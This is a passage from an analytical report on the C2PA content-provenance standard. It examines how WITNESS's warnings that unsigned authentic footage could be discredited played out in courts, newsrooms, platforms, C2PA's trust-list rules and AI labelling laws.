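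The danger is probably greater where the state controls how media is authenticated. In Egypt, when a party contests a video, the judge refers it to a committee under the state television network but makes the final decision. A missing signature could give officials there a plausible technical reason to reject footage of their own abuses.

Signed footage can also help victims, as in the 2018 Congolese trial of two commanders. WITNESS and TRIAL International trained lawyers for that case to record and preserve video. TRIAL's coordinator recalled that the atmosphere in the hearing changed dramatically when the footage played. He attributed the change to the power of the images, and WITNESS does not claim that the tribunal would have refused unsigned video.

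### Newsrooms

WITNESS expected newsrooms to avoid unsigned footage for fear of being fooled by a fake. To keep small outlets from falling behind, it suggested in 2019 that newsrooms share open-source tools, as they already did with SecureDrop, which whistleblowers use to send documents.

Seven years later, newsrooms had trouble signing even their own pictures. Schellmann and Kshirsagar draw on a workshop that Princeton and New York University held for journalists and technologists in June 2026. An engineer from a North American newsroom said there that its photo-import software had stripped the C2PA record until the newsroom persuaded the supplier to fix it. The publishing system then removed the record because it did not support the standard.

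Another established news organisation declined to take part in C2PA, arguing that its brand was its credibility and that adding another signal might weaken it. The results from Trattner and colleagues suggest otherwise, since labels raised trust even in outlets that the public already trusted, and slightly more in outlets that it did not. But as long as respected newsrooms keep publishing unsigned pictures, an editor has little reason to treat a missing signature as suspicious.

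These accounts come from a single workshop and do not show how common the problems are. In one that closely matches WITNESS's prediction, photographers on assignment in hostile places now deliberately carry cameras without the standard, because metadata could reveal where they are. As a result, Schellmann and Kshirsagar write, "the most dangerous reporting arrives looking the least verified". WITNESS had worried mainly about activists and citizen journalists, but professionals with an employer evidently face the same trade-off, though they at least have an editor who knows why the signature is missing.

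### Platforms

Social media companies had already learned that users misread simple marks. Twitter introduced its blue tick in 2009 to confirm that an account belonged to the person it named. In November 2017 it gave one to Jason Kessler, the white supremacist who had organised the Charlottesville rally, and suspended the programme within days because so many people took the tick as an endorsement. YouTube reported in 2019 that nearly a third of its users had misunderstood its own badge in the same way. WITNESS expected ticks on videos to cause the same confusion. Neither case shows what users thought of accounts without a badge, but people who take a tick as approval could easily think a video without one has been judged untrustworthy.

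Platforms can also make signed media look unsigned. Many still remove metadata and signatures from the pictures and videos they distribute, according to Schellmann and Kshirsagar, who do not measure how often. Platforms can make other labels less visible too, as Meta did when it replaced its "Made with AI" label with a vaguer "AI Info" tag that links to further details.

If 90% of the authentic videos in the imaginary set of 100 carry a signature but platforms strip half of these signatures, only 45% of authentic videos reach viewers still signed. An unsigned video then has about a 56% chance of being authentic, instead of the 19% it would have without stripping. Stripping therefore gives viewers less reason to doubt unsigned footage, but only if they know about it. Someone who has heard that nearly all cameras now sign, but not that platforms remove signatures, will still put the chance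 at 19%.

Jacobo Castellanos, writing for WITNESS in March 2025, called the split between content with and without provenance "tomorrow's great digital divide". That divide can also separate two copies of the same video if one has been stripped of its provenance data. Someone who did everything right when filming may therefore still have their video circulate without provenance.

In 2019 WITNESS also raised the possibility that platforms would rank signed videos higher in feeds and search results, so that fewer people would see the unsigned ones. This harm would not depend on viewers' beliefs. The experiments above could not detect it, because each one showed participants the unmarked item and asked them to judge it.

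## How did C2PA respond, and how far do its safeguards reach?

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), the industry group behind Content Credentials, accepted much of WITNESS's warning. It named the problem "implied falsehood" and rated it among the worst harms its standard could cause. But most of its remedies are advice that companies can ignore. In 2024 it also made trusted signatures harder for small toolmakers to get.

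### From the report to the standard

In late January 2020, Adobe, the New York Times and Twitter launched the Content Authenticity Initiative to push for shared provenance standards, and Gregory spoke at the launch. In the version of his talk that WITNESS (2020) published that May, he asked that any such system be built on the assumption that people have good reasons for not using it, or for leaving some edits unrecorded, such as a blurred face. In Rio, for example, people who filmed police violence had been driven from their homes after others identified them. WITNESS joined the initiative's working group and contributed to its white paper on standards, published that August.

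WITNESS joined C2PA when it formed in 2021. The companies leading C2PA included Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and Truepic, whose app WITNESS had reviewed in 2019. *Embedding Human Rights in Technical Standards* (Castellanos Rivadeneira and Gregory, 2025) explains that joining early let WITNESS help write C2PA's Guiding Principles. When a proposed feature threatened human rights, WITNESS could point to principles everyone had already accepted instead of arguing from the beginning each time.

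Under the clauses of the principles that Gregory and a colleague quoted in December 2021, C2PA "MUST" review its specifications for threats to human rights and for disproportionate risks to vulnerable groups. These clauses bind the people who write the standard but place no matching duty on a company that uses it to build a camera app.

### Rating the harms

WITNESS also pushed for a Threats and Harms Task Force, which it co-chairs. One part of the group looks for ways someone could attack the standard, and the part WITNESS leads looks for ways that using or abusing it could hurt people. This second part adapted methods from Microsoft and from BSR, which advises companies on human rights, and C2PA cites "Ticks or It Didn't Happen" as a basis for its judgements. WITNESS held consultations in Nairobi, Bogotá, São Paulo and Bangkok.

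Castellanos Rivadeneira and Gregory count 38 harms. The ratings table that C2PA (2024) issued in June 2024 has 34 rows, and a companion table of remedies lists at least two more harms, which have no ratings. One is that AI tools might write a user's personal details into the credentials.

Each row has five ratings: severity, scale, likelihood, frequency and disproportionate impact on vulnerable groups. Implied falsehood, which C2PA describes as the "discrediting of legitimate content sources" that lack its records, scores High on all five. Only six other harms do:

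- People with old devices or restricted internet access are shut out.
- The standard reinforces existing habits about whose accounts people believe.
- Small media and citizen journalists fall into a lower tier of public trust.
- People who cannot use the tools lose power to those who can.
- Viewers put too much confidence in technical signals.
- People cannot contest a wrong result.

Five of the seven are versions of what WITNESS feared in 2019. This is weak independent support for the fear, because WITNESS led the assessment and supplied much of its basis. The ratings are the task force's judgements and are not based on measurements. The assessment also looks less up to date than C2PA intended. Every rating in the June 2024 table matches the one C2PA gave in December 2021, although C2PA had rewritten its rules on signing in between. C2PA reworded one row to mention that niche tools may have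 difficulty joining its new trust list, but did not change that row's scores.

### Which safeguards are binding?

C2PA (2024) sorts its remedies into three groups: the specification, guidance for companies, and wider efforts such as lobbying. A tool has to follow the specification's requirements to conform to the standard, but the guidance is voluntary.

| Concern in 2019 (dilemma) | C2PA's answer | Does it bind companies? |
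|---|---|---|
| People who do not sign lose credibility (1) | C2PA tells viewers that missing credentials do not make content untrustworthy. | No. |
| Data exposes the person filming (2) | The standard's own data fields cannot hold explicit personal details, and users can redact some data. | The limit on personal details does. Asking for consent and offering controls are guidance. |
| Fear of surveillance silences people (3) | Use of the standard is opt-in. | Companies may choose whether to adopt it. Giving each user that choice is guidance. |
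| Platforms rank unsigned posts lower (8) | Platforms should consider who has access to the tools. | No. |
| Old phones cannot sign (12) | Open libraries exist for many systems, and the specification does not rule out old devices. | No. A company may still support only new phones. |
| People cannot appeal a verdict (11) | Future guidance should consider a right of appeal. | No. |

C2PA warns viewers against assuming that unsigned media is fake. It says some creators have "legitimate reasons" not to use the tools and that nobody should dismiss their work for it. But this guidance appears in a technical document on harms, which few people who see an unsigned video on their phones will read.

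C2PA partly addressed Gregory's request about blurred faces. It noted in its December 2021 remedies that a tool need not record editing techniques. Once a tool has recorded them, however, nobody can redact them without invalidating the record or making a new claim, so a person has to decide what to hide before signing.

C2PA has been slow to produce some of its guidance. In December 2021 it said that advice on a minimal version for older phones was "to be developed", and the same words appear in the June 2024 document. C2PA also expects that its signing tools will not run in pirated software, which shuts out people who cannot afford a licence.

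Castellanos Rivadeneira and Gregory still think guidance is worth writing, because it shapes how companies interpret the specification. They add that companies can easily sideline it, or point to it as proof that they have dealt with human rights when they have changed nothing. World Privacy Forum likewise found that a company's implementation could override some of C2PA's privacy guidance.

### What version 2.0 changed

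A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular holder. When someone checks a signed picture, the software tests the picture's signature with the signing tool's public key. It then tests the tool's certificate with the issuer's key, and repeats this for each issuer's certificate until it reaches an authority it already trusts.

Under version 1.0 of the standard, a tool could issue a certificate to itself. C2PA offered these self-signed certificates for people and small media outlets that could not get one from a certificate authority. It did not require any particular list of authorities. A tool could also sign on behalf of a named person or organisation.

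Version 2.0, released in January 2024, changed both rules. A signing tool, which C2PA calls a claim generator, now signs only for itself. Its signature counts as trusted only if its certificate traces back to an authority on a trust list that C2PA manages. C2PA acknowledges that this "may add barriers to smaller organizations or individuals" who want to sign their own records.

The change had a sound security reason. Anyone can make a certificate in a famous broadcaster's name and use it to sign a fake, and the signature will be valid. Without some list of trusted issuers, a valid signature from an unfamiliar signer doesn't show who signed the file. C2PA's security analysis lists spoofed certificates among the expected attacks, along with stolen keys and attempts to trick an authority into signing with another user's credentials.

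Unfortunately, the same reform strengthens the ratchet effect. A trust list makes signed fakes rarer, so a missing signature becomes stronger evidence that media is fake. It also makes trusted signatures harder to get for anyone whose tool is not part of the system.

A certificate that names an app instead of a person reveals less about people in danger. But the standard still uses an ordinary type of certificate, X.509, and Paquin points out that an authority can always recognise a certificate it issued. If the authority issued separate certificates to each phone, its records could help someone link a phone's videos together.

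News publishers that want to be named now have to rely on outside extensions, although C2PA's own *Human and Organizational Identity Recommendation* accepts that their identity is often critically important to audiences. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, runs a separate list of verified publishers. Its first participants included the BBC and CBC/Radio-Canada, which were already well known.

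The one fallback for tools outside the list is a private "address book" of signers the user knows, which software that checks credentials may offer but does not have to. An editor who has worked with a witness for years could add the witness's key and see her videos marked as trusted. The address book does not help a witness the editor has never met.

### Getting onto the list in 2026

At first C2PA kept only an unofficial list of authorities (C2PA, 2025). In June 2025 it soft-launched a conformance programme to run an official list. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Raising the bar for trust* compares the programme to the schemes that make sure Bluetooth and Wi-Fi devices work together. The programme has two levels of assurance, and Google's Pixel 10 was the first device to reach the higher one.

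A developer has to sign a legal agreement with C2PA, show that the product follows the specification, and document how it creates and protects its keys. According to Trust Over IP's *The C2PA Conformance Program* (2025), auditing every product would have delayed the launch, so in the first phase companies declare their own compliance. This makes entry easier for a small team, but also means the list initially offers less assurance than the word "conformance" suggests.

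On 1 January 2026, C2PA froze the interim list of certificates that early adopters had used. Certificates already on the list work until they expire, and pictures signed while those certificates were valid keep their status under the old rules. Checking software is allowed but not required to apply those rules, so an early adopter's archive could show as trusted in one program and not in another.

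Using C2PA need not cost much. C2PA's *FAQs* state that the specification carries no licence fee and that developers need not join the organisation, though certificate authorities set their own prices. One authority, SSL.com, gives conforming products a free certificate at the lower level for a year. In *Free C2PA Claim Signing Certificates*, its chief executive, Grove, asks "Who gets left out when the bar goes up?" and worries about small teams without much funding. SSL.com also sells a premium service, so it gains if more of these teams adopt the standard.

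Applicants still have to complete paperwork when the certificate is free. In *How to Submit to the C2PA Conformance Program*, SSL.com explains that it also checks an applicant's business registration and legal standing. A start-up can easily pass these checks, but an informal group of activists may be unable to if their country refuses to register them. Even if they could register, doing so could expose them.

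Open-source developers can use C2PA's free libraries, but using them is not enough to make a signature trusted. In *Why C2PA signing requires more than an SDK*, Shanley (2026) calls conformance "closer to product certification than open-source participation". Shanley writes for DigiCert, which sells a managed signing service as an alternative, but C2PA's rules support the description.

ProofMode shows how difficult it is to protect users' privacy and also have their media reported as trusted. Guardian Project's *Proofmode and C2PA* lists support for version 2 of the standard as a beta, built on official mobile libraries developed with Adobe. ProofMode's tools can also generate keys and self-signed certificates on the phone, which suits an activist who does not want any company to know about her. But a self-signed certificate does not trace back to an authority on C2PA's list, so software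 that relied only on the list would not report her video as trusted, even though its signature was valid. ProofMode's developers could seek conformance for the app and certificates from a listed authority, but its users would then depend on an outside issuer.

When version 1.0 came out, WITNESS (2022) already saw that open specifications would not be enough, and it called for funding for a diverse range of C2PA tools that would meet the needs of users around the world. That funding is needed even more now that each tool has to pass an evaluation and keep up with changing requirements.

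### Who can hear a complaint?

In June 2025, Castellanos Rivadeneira and Gregory thought it was too early to tell whether C2PA would give real priority to the harms it had identified, especially under commercial pressure. They proposed an independent body to deal with products that follow the specification but break the law, violate human rights or defeat the standard's purpose. The body could recommend penalties, including withdrawing a product's certificates.

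They want the body's findings to have real consequences within the conformance programme. Its members should come from many regions and backgrounds, and it should have a public charter with a process for review and appeal. It should be independent of C2PA, the certificate authorities and the companies that use the standard. Governments are missing from that list, which seems a serious gap. A state that wanted to disable an activists' app could try to persuade the body that the app was unlawful.

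C2PA does not appear to have answered the proposal publicly. Its 2024 remedies call for "parallel compliance mechanisms" to make products follow the Guiding Principles, which is close to what WITNESS wants. But the conformance programme, as C2PA describes it, tests whether products follow the specification and meet security requirements. The dispute process described by Trust Over IP is for disputes between C2PA and participating companies, and it gives no standing to a person whose video a product has wrongly flagged.

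That person's problem is the eleventh dilemma in "Ticks or It Didn't Happen", and Gregory raised it again at the 2020 launch by asking how people would "appeal" wrong decisions. Suppose a photographer's editing program damages the record in an authentic picture and a platform labels the credentials invalid. C2PA wrote the rules, an authority vouched for the editing program, and the platform chose the label. Each can reasonably say that someone else is responsible for the error. C2PA warns that invalid credentials do not always mean tampering, but the photographer cannot learn from that warning whom to ask for a correction.

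C2PA plans for its future guidance to draw on the Santa Clara Principles, which set out how platforms should explain their moderation decisions and let users challenge them. This guidance would help the photographer if platforms followed it. It would help much less when viewers disbelieve someone's unsigned video, because there is no company decision to appeal.

### What the law requires

Governments could make C2PA's optional system compulsory. In his 2020 talk, Gregory pointed to Singapore, where the government can declare what is true or false online, and to Tanzania, which restricts who counts as a journalist or may post on social media. He feared that such states would turn provenance tools against reporters and dissidents. C2PA's assessment rates laws that use its system to enforce journalists' identities as High severity and Moderate likelihood. C2PA's main defence is to lobby against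 such laws, because nothing in a standard can stop a government from making it compulsory.

The main recent laws on AI labels do not require people who film real events to sign their videos. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that supply AI generators to mark their output in a machine-readable form, and requires people who use AI professionally to disclose any deepfakes they make with it. The Act as passed in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for these duties, though the European Commission later proposed more time for generators already on the market. Shanley notes that neither this Act nor California's AI Transparency Act requires C2PA in particular.

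Under China's labelling rules, which took effect in September 2025, AI services must label what they generate, and users who post such material must declare it. Platforms must check files for hidden labels. If they find none but detect other traces of AI, they must mark the post as suspected AI content. Signing authentic footage remains voluntary, but a platform could mistakenly detect traces of AI in it and add the same warning.

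California comes closest to the infrastructure that WITNESS described in 2019. Its Act, as amended in 2025, covers AI companies from August 2026, large online platforms from January 2027 and makers of recording devices from 2028. Platforms will have to show users the standard provenance data they detect, and may not knowingly strip it where keeping it is technically feasible. This should help people who sign their media, but it will also weaken one innocent explanation for a missing signature, which is that a platform removed it.

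The rule for devices applies to new models first produced for sale in the state from 2028. Where feasible, they must embed provenance data by default, including the device's name and the time of recording, and give users a choice about including it. Signing stays legally voluntary, but WITNESS had asked for it to be opt-in, and this rule requires a frightened person to remember to opt out. Viewers who learn that new cameras sign by default may also suspect that the owner of an unsigned video was trying to hide something.
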